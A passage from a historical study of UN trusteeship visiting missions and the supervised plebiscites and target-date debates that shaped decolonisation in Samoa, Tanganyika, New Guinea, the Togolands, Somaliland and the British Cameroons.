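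The members came from Australia, India, Syria and the United States. They left New York on 7 August, spent 45 days in the Togolands and the Gold Coast, and talked to the British and French governments in London and Paris on the way back. On 18 October they adopted the special report, which recommended a plebiscite in British Togoland. The Assembly got its study on time only because a regular visit happened to be due. If it had asked a year later, France's reading could have delayed the study until the next regular visit, in about 1958.

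Special visits met less objection when the governments administering the territories wanted them. New Zealand suggested a separate mission to Western Samoa in 1959 to study whether the territory was ready to leave trusteeship, and the Council sent one. In January 1957 the Assembly decided to send a commission to French Togoland at France's invitation, outside the regular cycle. Article 87 gives the Assembly and the Council the same powers, so France's invitation is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that the Charter allowed only periodic missions. If France's consent was enough to make the 1957 visit lawful, it could have made a special mission lawful in 1955 too.

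## Four visiting missions and what governments did next

Reforms followed the visiting missions to Western Samoa in 1947, Tanganyika in 1954, the Pacific Islands in 1961 and New Guinea in 1962, but the missions did not necessarily cause them. A government might have already planned the same steps, or the territory's inhabitants might have forced the change anyway. To judge how much each mission mattered, it helps to know what the government already intended and who else was pressing it.

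### Western Samoa, 1947

New Zealand sent its draft trusteeship agreement for Western Samoa to the UN on 28 October 1946 and showed it to Samoan leaders two days later. The leaders were angry that nobody had consulted them first. In November chiefs and district representatives discussed the draft for four days without New Zealand officials, then petitioned for self-government. They wanted New Zealand to remain as "Protector and Adviser", as Britain was to the nearby kingdom of Tonga.

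New Zealand passed the petition on, and in April 1947 its delegate, Berendsen, asked the Trusteeship Council to investigate in Western Samoa. The Council agreed unanimously. It sent its American president, Francis Sayre, with Ryckmans of Belgium and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator. Sayre and Ryckmans arrived on 4 July and stayed until 28 August, apart from a short trip to Tonga. They spent about four times as long in the territory as the 1956 mission did. Cruz-Coke joined them on 9 July and left on 8 August.

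The mission concluded in its report (United Nations, 1947) that practically all Samoans wanted their own leaders to head the government as soon as possible. One district, Falealili, asked for a period of preparation first. The members could not agree on how many people elsewhere felt the same, because Samoan custom was to present a group's decision as unanimous. They thought Samoans could not yet run a modern central government without outside help, since very few had any secondary education and the administration had given them only minor posts. But they thought that people could learn to govern only by governing, and that New Zealand would risk more trouble by withholding too much power than by giving too much.

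On 27 August, as the mission prepared to leave, New Zealand's acting prime minister, Walter Nash, announced a new system of government. Samoans then held 4 of the 13 seats on the Legislative Council. The plan would give them 14 of the 25 ordinary votes in a new legislature and leave New Zealand's Administrator with only a casting vote. The rest of the plan closely resembled the mission's advice. The Fautua in the table were the three highest-ranking Samoan advisers.

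| Subject | The mission's advice | New Zealand's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Council of State | A New Zealand High Commissioner and the three Fautua head the government together | The Administrator and the three Fautua meet to advise the Administrator on important policy |
| Financial bills | Only the High Commissioner can introduce them | The Administrator must consent before anyone introduces them |
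| New Zealand's control | Keeps the constitution, external relations, defence, currency, loans, foreign exchange and audit | Must approve laws on several subjects, including external affairs, defence, currency, immigration and the public service |
| Veto | The High Commissioner can disallow any law | New Zealand can disallow local laws |

Samoan leaders had asked for more than Nash's plan offered. Their proposal barred New Zealand from vetoing laws on land sales or most immigration, and it let the Samoan assembly appeal to the UN against other vetoes. Nash's plan included no such appeal.

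New Zealand made its announcement before the mission adopted its report on 12 September, but the two had been talking all summer, so the order of events does not show that New Zealand acted independently. According to the United Nations report, New Zealand was considering plans before the mission arrived, and its officials held their own talks with Samoan leaders during the visit. The mission also shared its views informally with New Zealand and the Samoan leaders. It feared that the formal UN process would delay reform until the end of 1948, and that Samoan leaders would refuse any offer from New Zealand in case the UN later recommended a better one.

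Quentin-Baxter's 1987 legal history, *The independence of Western Samoa*, likewise describes New Zealand working out its plan during the mission's inquiry and then introducing it with the mission's endorsement. Prime Minister Peter Fraser had accepted self-government as a legitimate aim in 1944 but thought it would take time. New Zealand also had reason to fear renewed resistance, since a Samoan movement called the Mau had practically paralysed its administration from 1926 to 1936, and supporters put on the Mau uniform again shortly before the mission arrived. New Zealand's concern for its international standing was another motive, according to Te Ara's *UN mission arrives in Samoa, 1947*. The petition and the visit therefore probably made New Zealand act sooner, and perhaps more generously, on a policy it already favoured.

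### Western Samoa's path to independence

When a mission came in 1950, Samoan leaders again asked for immediate self-government. That mission also thought it was too soon, but suggested an executive council, which New Zealand created in 1952. In 1953, shortly before the next mission arrived, New Zealand announced plans for a constitutional convention. The convention met in late 1954, and by the middle of 1956 the two sides had agreed on most of a plan for self-government in 1960. The 1956 mission praised the plan's timetable, according to the United Nations (1961). After 1950, New Zealand often had its next step ready when a mission arrived, and the missions mostly approved.

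The annual reports may have put steadier pressure on New Zealand than the missions did. Guy Powles, High Commissioner from 1949 to 1960, wanted faster change than some ministers and officials in Wellington did. He told the Trusteeship Council in New York about each new transfer of power. According to Quentin-Baxter, he then used the preparation of the following year's report as a "ratchet" to secure agreement to the next transfer. UN supervision helped Powles because his government would not want to report a year without progress.

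For most of the 1950s the aim was internal self-government for Samoa, with New Zealand still handling foreign affairs as Britain did for Tonga. Powles seems to have made the first concrete proposal for full independence, after discussions with New Zealand's constitutional adviser, C. C. Aikman. By the time the 1959 mission was about to leave for Samoa, Nash was ready to tell it that he expected independence at the end of 1961. The UN had some influence on this change. In Kahu Despatches' *New Zealand Decolonises*, a former official recalls New Zealand's New York office warning that the General Assembly might be reluctant to end the trusteeship if Samoa became a protectorate. The official thought the UN would probably have accepted a protectorate eventually, and was more worried that it would not last.

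The 1959 mission did get Samoan leaders to accept a vote by all adults, which they regarded as contrary to Samoan custom. Samoans voted through their *matai*, the heads of extended families. New Zealand already planned a plebiscite on the territory's future, and the mission recommended that every adult take part so that nobody could dispute the result. Samoan leaders agreed because they wanted the trusteeship to end.

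On 9 May 1961, about 86 percent of eligible adults voted in the plebiscite. According to the United Nations report, 83 percent of all votes, including spoiled and blank ones, favoured the new constitution, and 79 percent favoured independence on 1 January 1962. Western Samoa became independent on that date. It kept the *matai* vote for most seats in its parliament, so the mission's advice had changed who could vote in the plebiscite but not in ordinary elections.

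### Tanganyika, 1954

A regular visiting mission toured East Africa from July to October 1954. Britain had not asked it to endorse anything. Reid of New Zealand chaired it, and the other members were Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The majority wanted Britain to set a timetable for Tanganyika's self-government, which they thought possible within about 20 to 25 years. They also recommended early elections and more training of Africans for senior government posts. Britain was about to give Africans, Asians and Europeans ten seats each on the unofficial side of the legislature, although Africans were the great majority of the population. The mission suggested keeping this arrangement for only three years.

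Reid dissented from all the main recommendations. The Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, called this "a very significant fact" when he answered questions in parliament in March 1955 (Hansard, 1955). The dissent helped Britain treat the timetable as the opinion of three individuals. Lennox-Boyd said the timetable was "wholly unacceptable" and that the report contained too many errors to have any authority. He accepted the advice on training Africans for the civil service, but only because it broadly matched what Britain already intended. He also said that Britain alone would decide whether to carry out any recommendation.

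Some critics of the timetable were more sympathetic to African politicians. Eirene White, a Labour member, told the Commons in April that self-government might become possible before the distant target date, and that the date would then delay it. She also faulted the mission for saying too little about roads, water and Tanganyika's need for outside money (Hansard, 1955). She was right that self-government could come sooner. The mission's estimate pointed to the mid or late 1970s, but Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961.

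### An American member and his government

Sears had supported the timetable as an individual, and mission members were supposed to answer only to the Council, but Britain and Belgium complained to the US State Department. According to the 1955 *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)*, the department then instructed Sears to tell the Council that his government did not think a timetable was realistic for Tanganyika or Ruanda-Urundi. On 25 February 1955 he stated that the United States opposed the idea for Tanganyika, adding that his own views differed somewhat.

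Sears thought the United States should make friends with Africans even if this annoyed its European allies, but the department wanted to do so without alienating those allies. His case suggests how fragile a mission's independence could be. In East Africa he had been free to write what he thought, but the mission's recommendations needed votes in the Council, where he represented the United States. By May, Lennox-Boyd could tell parliament that the Council had not endorsed the mission's main political recommendations, including the timetable (Hansard, 1955).

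The idea returned in a weaker form in 1956, when the United States asked Britain and Belgium to consider intermediate targets with dates, instead of a date for self-government itself. *Letter From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)* gives the example of adding perhaps three or more Africans to Tanganyika's legislature after about three years. Sears had urged this course on his government from the start. The Council adopted recommendations for such targets on 2 April, although Britain and Belgium opposed them, according to an editor's footnote to the letter. The 1954 mission therefore had some effect on what the Council asked for, mainly because Sears, one of the mission's members, kept arguing for the idea inside his own government.

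### Nyerere goes to New York

In early 1955 Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher, appeared before the Council as president of the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), a nationalist party founded the previous July. He supported the mission's idea of a timetable and asked Britain to declare that Tanganyika's future government would be primarily African. The contents list of the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Fifteenth Session Official Records* shows that the Council also heard Sir Charles Phillips, who chaired an organisation of unofficial members of Tanganyika's legislature.

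Government representatives on the Council also disagreed about race. According to a United Nations summary of members' views, Syria's delegate endorsed the mission's conclusions and accused Britain of wanting to reinforce racial divisions by law, while New Zealand's delegate saw racial harmony.

Nyerere lost his teaching job because of the trip, but it also raised his standing. White told the Commons that the heads of his mission school considered his politics incompatible with teaching. She had also heard that the government might withhold its contribution to his salary for the time he spent in New York, which she said would be "a really shabby thing to do". Nyerere reported back to a very large open-air meeting in Dar es Salaam. The *Tanganyika Standard*, a newspaper not known for favouring him, praised his balanced views there.

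The government was also restricting the party. Another Labour member, John Hynd, said in the same Hansard debate that officials had registered only 6 of TANU's 30 branches. On 1 November 1954, soon after the mission's tour ended, they refused to register the Lake Province branch, and the government took its assets. The official reason was that the branch threatened, or was likely to threaten, "peace, order and good government". Hynd had asked several times what the branch had done, and Lennox-Boyd had replied that saying more would not be in the public interest.

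Lennox-Boyd complained that the mission had paid far too much attention to TANU and too little to chiefs and elected councils. But TANU still had to win support at home, and it did so in the elections of 1958 and 1959, when candidates it supported won nearly every contested seat. Britain was also speeding up its withdrawal from Africa by then. These two developments explain the date of independence much better than the mission's report does, since Britain rejected the report's timetable and then moved far faster than the mission had proposed. The mission's more lasting contribution was probably to help make Nyerere known as a leader outside Tanganyika.

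### The Pacific Islands, 1961

In 1960 the Council decided to send a separate mission to the Pacific Islands, because the islands were far apart and hard to reach and its members wanted to study them more closely. Carlos Salamanca of Bolivia led the mission, and the other members came from Belgium, India and Britain. According to United Nations records, it spent 31 days in the territory, only three more than the 1956 mission.

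The visitors found that the United States had neglected the islands. The economy had not recovered from the war, and transport between islands was poor. Many islanders were still waiting to be paid for war damage or for land the American military used. The mission called for more investment and faster political development. The criticisms were awkward for President John F. Kennedy's new administration because in December 1960 the General Assembly had called for immediate steps to transfer power in all trust territories and colonies.

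Kennedy's government responded quickly. In 1962 Congress raised the limit on annual spending in the islands from $7.5 million to $17.5 million. In 1963 Kennedy sent a team led by the economist Anthony Solomon to study the territory's needs. Much of the new money went into schools, and in 1965 the islanders got an elected legislature for the whole territory, the Congress of Micronesia.

The United States also had strategic reasons for the spending. The islands stretched across much of the western Pacific, and the United States used Kwajalein, in the Marshalls, to test missiles. In April 1962 Kennedy adopted the aim of bringing the territory into a permanent relationship with the United States. Solomon's team recommended development spending partly to win the islanders' support for that relationship before they voted on their future. The UN visiting mission, by contrast, had wanted the islands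 to develop so that their people could choose freely.

The mission probably deserves some credit for the timing and size of the increase, since spending had stayed low for years and rose soon after its criticism. But Washington might have spent more anyway once it wanted to keep the islands. Criticizing the neglect gave the mission no control over what the United States hoped to gain by ending it.

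### New Guinea, 1962

Sir Hugh Foot, who led the 1962 mission, had been a British colonial governor in Jamaica and Cyprus. The other members were Salamanca again, Bhadkamkar of India and Delmas Nucker, who had until recently governed the Pacific Islands for the United States. Australia could not easily claim that this group knew nothing about running a territory. The mission spent 36 days in New Guinea. The Council had told it to pay special attention to the Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence, an instruction earlier missions had not received.

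New Guinea shared a Legislative Council with Australia's own colony of Papua. Only 12 of the council's 37 members were elected, and half of those were Australian. Foot's mission called for all adults to elect a parliament of about 100 members by 1964. It also wanted the World Bank to study the economy and Australia to do much more about higher education.

Australia held elections for a new House of Assembly in early 1964, within the mission's deadline. All adults could vote, and Papua and New Guinea shared an electoral roll. The House had 64 members instead of 100. Ten were Australian officials, and another ten seats were reserved for non-indigenous candidates. The World Bank sent its mission in 1963, and the territory's first university began teaching in 1966.

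Australia had already started to move in this direction. Its prime minister, Robert Menzies, had said in 1960 that it was better to give a territory independence too soon than too late. In 1962 a committee of the Legislative Council studied political change and proposed the form the new House took. Paul Hasluck, the minister responsible, had been working towards a larger elected body, though with less urgency than Foot. The pressure grew in August 1962, when the Netherlands agreed to give up the western half of the island, which passed to Indonesia the following year.

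Australia already had the idea of an elected legislature, but Foot's mission set a public deadline and argued for a much larger legislature. Australia met the deadline but kept more control over the House than the mission wanted. Of the four missions, this one is perhaps the best evidence that a visit sped up a reform, although the local committee might have produced a similar House at about the same time without the visit.

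Independence came slowly after the House was set up. For the rest of the 1960s Australian ministers said the inhabitants would decide when they were ready, and many people in the highlands feared that early independence would leave them under the control of better-educated coastal groups. The pace quickened after 1972, when Michael Somare formed a coalition government in the territory and Australians elected a Labor government under Gough Whitlam, who wanted independence soon. Papua New Guinea became self-governing in December 1973 and independent on 16 September 1975, more than thirteen years after Foot's visit.

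## Target dates and supervised votes in Africa

Somaliland was the only trust territory whose agreement said when the trust would end. Elsewhere the Administering Authority and the General Assembly had to agree on when a territory was ready and what it would become. The Assembly tried to settle the timing by asking for target dates. In the Togolands and the British Cameroons, votes decided what each territory would become, and the outcomes depended partly on who chose the question and how officials grouped the ballots.

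### Somaliland's ten-year limit

The UN could insist on a date for Somaliland because Italy had given up all claim to it in the 1947 peace treaty. In November 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the territory become independent ten years after the Assembly approved a trusteeship agreement. It approved the agreement on 2 December 1950, so the trust had to end by 2 December 1960. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Report of the Committee for Italian Somaliland to the Trusteeship Council* (1950) contains the draft agreement, which six states negotiated with Italy. No Somali party asked to address them. The draft required Italy to submit, at least 18 months before the trust ended, a plan for handing over all the functions of government.

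The three-state Advisory Council in Mogadishu was much closer to the administration than any visiting mission. The draft gave it free access to any information it needed. Italy had to seek its advice on every step towards self-government, on economic and educational plans, on emergency laws, and before letting outsiders acquire more than 1,000 acres of farmland. Italy did not have to follow the advice, but the Advisory Council's members could speak in the Trusteeship Council or send it written reports, so the Trusteeship Council could hear from people Italy had consulted before acting.

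This worked only if the three members stayed in Somaliland and got along. In 1952 a drafting committee of the Trusteeship Council hoped that all three would remain there long enough to do their job. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of the annual report on the Trust Territory of Somaliland* records that in June 1953 the Philippine member, Pastrana, said the atmosphere a year earlier had not been "conducive at all" to the Advisory Council's work. Since then, he reported, the members had cooperated and dealt with all but one of the matters before them. He also praised Italy's good faith very warmly, so he may not have been a demanding critic of Italy.

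Pastrana's speech shows how a fixed date affected planning. He reminded the Council that independence was seven years and five months away, then worked backwards from that date. Somalis held only 2 of the 27 posts of Resident, the official in charge of a district, and he wanted them to hold all 27 by 1955. He wanted a constitutional convention two years before independence. The number of schools had grown from 30 to 175 since Italy took over, but he thought the territory still needed many more teachers. In the security force, Somalis made up 2,984 of the 3,743 members but only 16 of the 100 officers.

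Setting an independence date did not ensure that every problem would be solved by then. In 1955 one member of the Trusteeship Council warned that passively waiting for the trust to run out would be disastrous, according to a UN Trusteeship Council summary. In 1956 Italy said that Somaliland would probably be unable to balance its budget after independence and would need four to five million dollars a year in aid. The border with Ethiopia was also unsettled, although the Assembly had twice urged the two sides to speed up their talks, according to the United Nations study of Article 76. It was still unsettled at independence. In 1957 an attacker in Mogadishu killed Kamal al-Din Salah, Egypt's member of the Advisory Council, and the killing caused a political crisis, according to Geeska.

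The preparations nevertheless finished early. The trusteeship agreement did not clearly say whether Somaliland needed a constitution before independence, but the administration started drafting one so that it would be ready in time, according to Trunji's *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution* (2018). In 1959 the Legislative Assembly of Somalia asked Italy to request independence before the set date. That November the UN Advisory Council for Somaliland reported on the remaining work in its *Memorandum of the United Nations Advisory Council*. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months ahead of the deadline. The deadline had prevented Italy from prolonging the trust by arguing that the country was not ready, though it had not guaranteed that the country would be.

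### The Assembly asks for other dates

In January 1952, Haiti, India, Lebanon, the Philippines and Yemen proposed asking the other Administering Authorities to estimate in each annual report when their territories would reach self-government or independence, and to describe the steps planned towards it. Britain moved to delete the request for an estimate.

In the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee 240th Meeting* (1952), France and Australia repeated the objection from 1946 that nobody could predict when a territory would be ready. France's delegate, Pignon, added that changing a date later would upset people in the territory. Belgium's delegate, Ryckmans, said that economic forces outside a government's control could disrupt its plans, and that a distant date might slow progress. Pignon and Britain's delegate also argued that Somaliland was no precedent because the other agreements had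 a different basis. That was true, but the difference was mostly that the other governments had been able to refuse a date in 1946.

India's delegate, Mani, replied that both sides in India's struggle for independence had agreed they needed a time limit. Without one, he said, neither rulers nor inhabitants would get into the right frame of mind for a transfer of power. Lebanon's delegate, Sohl, answered the point about distant dates by saying that a government could always grant independence sooner. This happened in Somaliland. Sohl's answer is weaker where a government wants to stay, since it could use an official date of 1975 to argue against leaving in 1965.

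The Assembly kept the request for estimates and adopted the resolution by 38 votes to 8, with 11 abstentions. No state that could supply an estimated date voted for it. The UN General Assembly's *Attainment by the Trust Territories of the objective of self-government* (1952) shows that Australia, Belgium, Britain, France and New Zealand voted against it and the United States abstained.

The governments left the estimates out of their reports. In 1953 the Assembly repeated its request and told the Trusteeship Council to write a separate section on each territory's progress. The Council included the facts in its 1954 report but said it had not had time to draw conclusions. It left the section out in 1955, and the Assembly noted the omission "with regret" by 43 votes to 11, with 9 abstentions. In early 1956 the Council considered inviting the governments to report on the subject before the Assembly's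 next session. Opponents said such reporting would reduce schooling, health and economic growth to "sterile formulae". The proposal failed after two 7 to 7 ties.

The Council voted 10 to 2 to have its own drafting committees write conclusions about each territory's progress. These conclusions led to the request for intermediate targets that Mason Sears had promoted within the American government. The United States supplied some political targets for the Pacific Islands but no final date.

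In *Attainment of self-government or independence by Trust Territories* (1957), adopted on 26 February by 45 votes to 14 with 16 abstentions, the UN General Assembly recommended that Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, French Togoland and the two Cameroons reach self-government or independence "at an early date", and again asked for estimates of when they would. All five left trusteeship within about five years, but Britain, France and Belgium were giving up most of their African colonies in the same period, including many that had never been under trusteeship. The Assembly's resolutions kept the governments explaining why they had no dates, but there is little sign that the resolutions determined when the governments left.

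### From Ewe unity to a leaked plan

In Togoland, the inhabitants were the first to ask for a vote. The border drawn after the First World War had divided the Ewe among French Togoland, British Togoland and the Gold Coast. In 1947 an Ewe movement petitioned the Trusteeship Council to unite them, preferably under British administration. According to Heise's *United Nations Colonial Complicity in Decolonization Referenda* (2021), the movement's main spokesman, Sylvanus Olympio, suggested a plebiscite to decide which power should govern. Britain and France preferred to treat the petition as a complaint about the economic hardship the border caused.

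Olympio's party, the Comité de l'Unité Togolaise (CUT), was winning elections in French Togoland, and in 1949 a visiting mission recommended steps that favoured unification. France then supported rival parties, restricted public meetings and changed the voters' register to the CUT's disadvantage. The CUT boycotted elections from 1951 to 1955, which weakened its case at the UN. Britain's delegate suggested that the unificationists appealed to the UN because they expected to lose at home.

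By then the movement had allied itself with the Togoland Congress, a party in British Togoland led by Senyo Antor, and now wanted to unite the two Togolands and make them independent. This aim could attract supporters beyond the Ewe, but it was harder to win support for it in the north of British Togoland, where the Dagomba and Mamprusi had relatives in the Gold Coast and wanted to stay with them.

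Britain and Kwame Nkrumah, the Gold Coast's leader, both wanted British Togoland to join the Gold Coast. A plan marked "Most Secret" described a plebiscite as unacceptable and recommended persuading the UN by having it "bombarded by a broadside of petitions" in favour of integration. Someone stole the document from Nkrumah's office, and Antor revealed it at the UN in 1953. Heise quotes it from a pamphlet by Antor, who had an obvious interest in publicising it, but also cites a British telegram about the theft. The plan suggests that officials thought a government could organise petitions as well as receive them. Heise argues that the plan's exposure made a vote unavoidable, because the UN would no longer accept integration on the basis of petitions.

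In 1953 the Assembly also recommended reviving a joint council of representatives from both Togolands, which could have advised on unification. Britain reported practical difficulties, and France reported that most people in its territory opposed the idea. According to the United Nations study, neither government re-established the council. The two territories therefore went into their votes without a shared body that could negotiate for them.

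### Who chose the question, the date and the unit

In 1954, as the Gold Coast approached independence, Britain proposed consulting the people of British Togoland. It argued that the territory was too small and poor to stand alone, and that its people would be self-governing if they became equal citizens of a self-governing Gold Coast. Britain could also be fairly confident of the result. British Togoland had taken part in the Gold Coast's general election that year, and according to Heise, the voting pattern pointed to a majority for integration in the territory as a whole.

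The Assembly agreed to consult the inhabitants of British Togoland, and listed unification with an independent French Togoland among the possible outcomes. But the Fourth Committee voted 23 to 10 against a Polish amendment that would have applied the decision to both Togolands. This left only British Togoland voting, which made unification difficult.

In November 1955 the British and French colonial ministers, Alan Lennox-Boyd and Henri Teitgen, met and agreed to hold separate votes. France would announce its own only after the British one was over, so that nobody could demand equal treatment for the two territories. Teitgen also wanted an assurance that the question in the British vote would not refer, even indirectly, to the future of French Togoland. Heise found the record of this meeting in the French colonial archives.

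The visiting mission of 1955 had already drafted two questions to find out whether voters wanted British Togoland to be integrated with an independent Gold Coast, or separated from it and kept under trusteeship until its future was settled. One of the mission's four members wanted the territory to have its own political institutions before any vote, to limit interference by parties based in the Gold Coast. The other three thought this would only cause delay.

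Britain accepted the plebiscite but disliked the second choice, continued trusteeship, because it did not want to keep administering the territory on those terms. India's draft resolution omitted that choice, leaving only a question about "union" with the Gold Coast. India preferred "union" to "integration" partly because it left open whether Togoland would have any autonomy inside the new state. Liberia moved to restore the second choice, and the Fourth Committee agreed by 20 votes to 17, with 16 abstentions. Even then, a voter who wanted to join French Togoland could only choose continued trusteeship and hope for another vote later.

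The Committee made another close decision about how to count. The mission had recommended dividing the territory into four units:

- the north;
- the Kpandu and Ho districts in the south, taken together;
- two parts of the Buem-Krachi district, which lay between the other units.

Each unit would follow its own majority, except that a part of Buem-Krachi that disagreed with the areas on both sides would have to follow them. Britain had serious doubts but said it would accept this if most members did. Teitgen had told Lennox-Boyd that the units would prejudge the result and "balkanize" Africa. Liberia's amendment to adopt the units failed by 15 votes to 13, with 24 abstentions, so a change of two votes could have given Kpandu and Ho a separate decision.

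Olympio asked for both Togolands to vote in 1957. France replied that its territory was not developed enough to vote so soon. The Assembly asked Britain to hold the vote in its territory "without delay", and people there voted on 9 May 1956.

### The plebiscite of 9 May 1956

The British Togoland plebiscite was the first independence plebiscite that the UN supervised. A British official, Sir John Dring, ran it, and a Mexican diplomat, Eduardo Espinosa y Prieto, supervised it for the UN with a team of observers. Voters had to have lived in the territory for at least 12 of the previous 24 months. About 83 percent of the 194,230 people on the register voted. The figures come from the United Nations' *The Future of the Togolands*.

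| District | Union with the Gold Coast | Separation and continued trusteeship | Share for union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamprusi (north) | 17,870 | 3,429 | 84% |
| Dagomba (north) | 28,083 | 6,549 | 81% |
| Gonja (north) | 3,166 | 2,729 | 54% |
| Buem-Krachi (south) | 28,178 | 18,775 | 60% |
| Kpandu (south) | 8,581 | 17,029 | 34% |
| Ho (south) | 7,217 | 18,981 | 28% |
| Whole territory | 93,095 | 67,492 | 58% |

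The three southern districts together voted 54,785 to 43,976 for separation. Heise mistakenly gives these numbers as an overall result in favour of integration. The mission's plan would have kept Kpandu and Ho under trusteeship because almost 70 percent of their voters chose separation. Britain pointed out that the two districts made up only about one-seventh of the territory's land, but they had cast nearly a third of the votes.

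Britain's argument against dividing the territory still had some merit. Kpandu and Ho would have been a very small trust territory with an uncertain future, next to a new state that wanted them. Keeping them under trusteeship would also have delayed their inhabitants' independence, which several delegations regarded as the worse outcome.

Espinosa y Prieto reported that the vote had been completely free and fair. The Togoland Congress did not dispute this, but it objected to treating the territory as one unit. Some delegates in the Fourth Committee shared its concern and complained that nobody knew what kind of constitution the new state would have. The Assembly approved the union on 13 December 1956 by 63 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. British Togoland became part of Ghana on 6 March 1957.

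### France's referendum and the 1958 election

France revealed its plan a few weeks after the British vote. A law of 23 June 1956 provided for a statute that gave French Togoland its own government and legislature within the French Union, the association of France and its overseas territories. Voters could choose the statute, which France would treat as the end of the trust, or continued trusteeship, but not independence.

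In July France asked the Trusteeship Council to send observers. Supporters of the request argued that observers would give the UN an impartial account of the vote, and France accepted wording that left the UN's final position open. Opponents had not seen the statute or the law, and they thought the Assembly should settle with France how to end a trust. Heise adds that observers could have appeared to endorse the result. The Council tied 7 to 7 twice, so it sent no observers. This time the tie hurt an administering state, because a UN presence would have made France's referendum more credible.

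France held the vote anyway on 28 October and put one of its own senior officials in charge. From a register of 438,175, it reported 313,458 votes for the statute, or 93 percent of the votes cast, and 22,320 for continued trusteeship. The unificationist parties had boycotted the referendum because they could not sit on the committee that revised the register, so the margin is a poor measure of their support. Historians disagree about how much rigging there was in French elections in Togo more generally. Heise cites Amenumey, who thinks there was little doubt that it was systematic, and Keese, who finds only a few isolated cases.

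France then asked the UN to end the trusteeship. In January 1957 the Assembly welcomed the reforms but kept the trust in place. It recommended electing a new legislature by universal adult suffrage and, at France's invitation, sent a commission of six states to see how the statute worked. The resolution passed by 53 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations yearbook. The commission also thought the statute was a significant advance, but called for the UN to supervise the new election.

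The CUT took part in the April 1958 election and, to general surprise, won clearly. Olympio became head of the government and led Togo to independence in 1960 instead of keeping it in the French Union.

The second vote, eighteen months after the first, produced almost the opposite result. This was probably partly because UN supervision gave the CUT more confidence that taking part was worthwhile. The end of the boycott and wider suffrage mattered too, and a party can win an election for reasons unrelated to a territory's status. Still, if the Assembly had accepted France's referendum as final, the trust would have ended before Olympio's supporters had a fair chance to vote. Refusing to accept it was among the strongest uses of the UN's power over how a trust ended, since France needed the UN's agreement to terminate the trust even though it could organise a vote alone.

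### Two votes in the north of the British Cameroons

Britain governed the British Cameroons as part of Nigeria, much as it had governed British Togoland as part of the Gold Coast. The south had its own legislature and executive by the mid-1950s, while the north belonged to Nigeria's Northern Region. According to the United Nations study, the Trusteeship Council noted in 1955 that these arrangements might hinder the territory as a whole from developing towards separate independence. It still welcomed them as an important step forward.

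Nigeria was due to become independent in October 1960, so the British Cameroons needed a decision about its future. This time the Assembly let the north and south decide separately. In November 1959 voters in the north could either join Nigeria or postpone the decision. Only men could vote. Most chose to postpone, which many observers took as a protest against the local authorities rather than a rejection of Nigeria. The Assembly then asked Britain to separate the north's administration from Nigeria's and to hold another vote that included women.

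Both parts of the British Cameroons voted in February 1961 on whether to join Nigeria or the former French territory of Cameroon. The UN supervised all three votes, and Dring administered the 1961 plebiscites for Britain, as he had the one in Togoland.

| Vote | Join Nigeria | Other choice |
|---|---|---|
| North, November 1959 | 42,788 | 70,546 to decide later |
| North, February 1961 | 146,296 | 97,659 to join Cameroon |
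| South, February 1961 | 97,741 | 233,571 to join Cameroon |

The choice of counting unit again decided the outcome. In 1961, about 331,000 people across the whole territory voted for Cameroon and 244,000 for Nigeria. If the UN had counted all the votes together, as it had in British Togoland, the north would have gone to Cameroon against the wishes of most of its voters. Counting the north and south separately respected both majorities but broke up the trust territory. The UN had no consistent rule about whether regional majorities or keeping a territory together mattered more.

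Separate independence was not on the ballot in either part. The southern politicians John Foncha and Emmanuel Endeley disagreed about what to ask voters, and accepted the choice between the two neighbours after long negotiations at the UN in 1959. Britain doubted that the south could support itself, and many African governments did not want more small states. These were reasonable concerns to raise in a campaign, but because the option was not on the ballot, nobody could find out how many southerners would have chosen independence despite them.

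### The Northern Cameroons judgment

Cameroon blamed Britain for the loss of the north. It complained that Britain had governed the area as part of Nigeria instead of as a separate territory, and had not properly separated the two administrations before the 1961 vote. The trusteeship agreement allowed UN members to take disputes about its application to the International Court of Justice. Cameroon filed its case on 30 May 1961, two days before the agreement for the north ended.

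On 2 December 1963 the Court decided, by 10 votes to 5, that it could not rule on the merits. The Assembly had accepted the plebiscite and ended the trust, and a judgment could not undo either decision. Cameroon had asked only for a declaration that Britain had broken the agreement, not for compensation. The Court thought that such a declaration would have no practical effect on anyone's legal rights or obligations, and that issuing it would therefore be incompatible with its role as a court.

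The judgment showed how hard it was to use the legal remedy in the agreements. The inhabitants could not sue at all. Cameroon had joined the UN only in September 1960, so it had about eight months to bring its case before the trust ended. Another member could have sued earlier, but that would have meant confronting Britain over a territory in which it might have no direct interest. Once the Assembly ended a trust, a government could escape any judgment on whether it had kept to the trust's terms.

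### Was the UN complicit?

Heise argues that the UN was "unwittingly complicit" in British and French plans for the territories. It supervised a vote whose question, timing and unit suited them, and its approval made the division of Togoland look like the inhabitants' choice. Heise accepts that the 1956 plebiscite was democratic, legal and largely free of manipulation, but he objects to what happened before polling day. He also points out that the Administering Authority normally controlled how a vote was organised, while the UN could do little more than criticise it or refuse to recognise the result.

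The historian Digre compared the Togoland votes with each other and with the 1961 vote in the Cameroons. According to Heise's summary, Digre views UN oversight more favourably because it generally produced peaceful results. This was an achievement in territories where the losing side had strong grievances. But a peaceful vote can still offer voters a poor choice, so Digre's point does not answer Heise's main objection.

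Heise's charge fits British Togoland best, although "unwittingly" is not quite right. Delegates had seen the leaked plan, and in 1954 Haiti's delegate warned them that integrating British Togoland would help France absorb French Togoland. They may not have known about the meeting between Lennox-Boyd and Teitgen, but they knew roughly what both governments wanted. Many voted as they did because they wanted the Gold Coast to become independent quickly. The Fourth Committee rejected the four units and a consultation in both Togolands, so the UN's members share responsibility for the result.

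The charge fits French Togoland much less well, since the UN refused to accept France's referendum and then supervised an election that France's allies lost. Heise suggests that the CUT's victory may show that a simultaneous vote in both Togolands would have led to reunification. That is possible, but only French Togoland voted in this election. Most voters in British Togoland had chosen union with the Gold Coast over continued trusteeship, and the north would probably have resisted leaving the Gold Coast.

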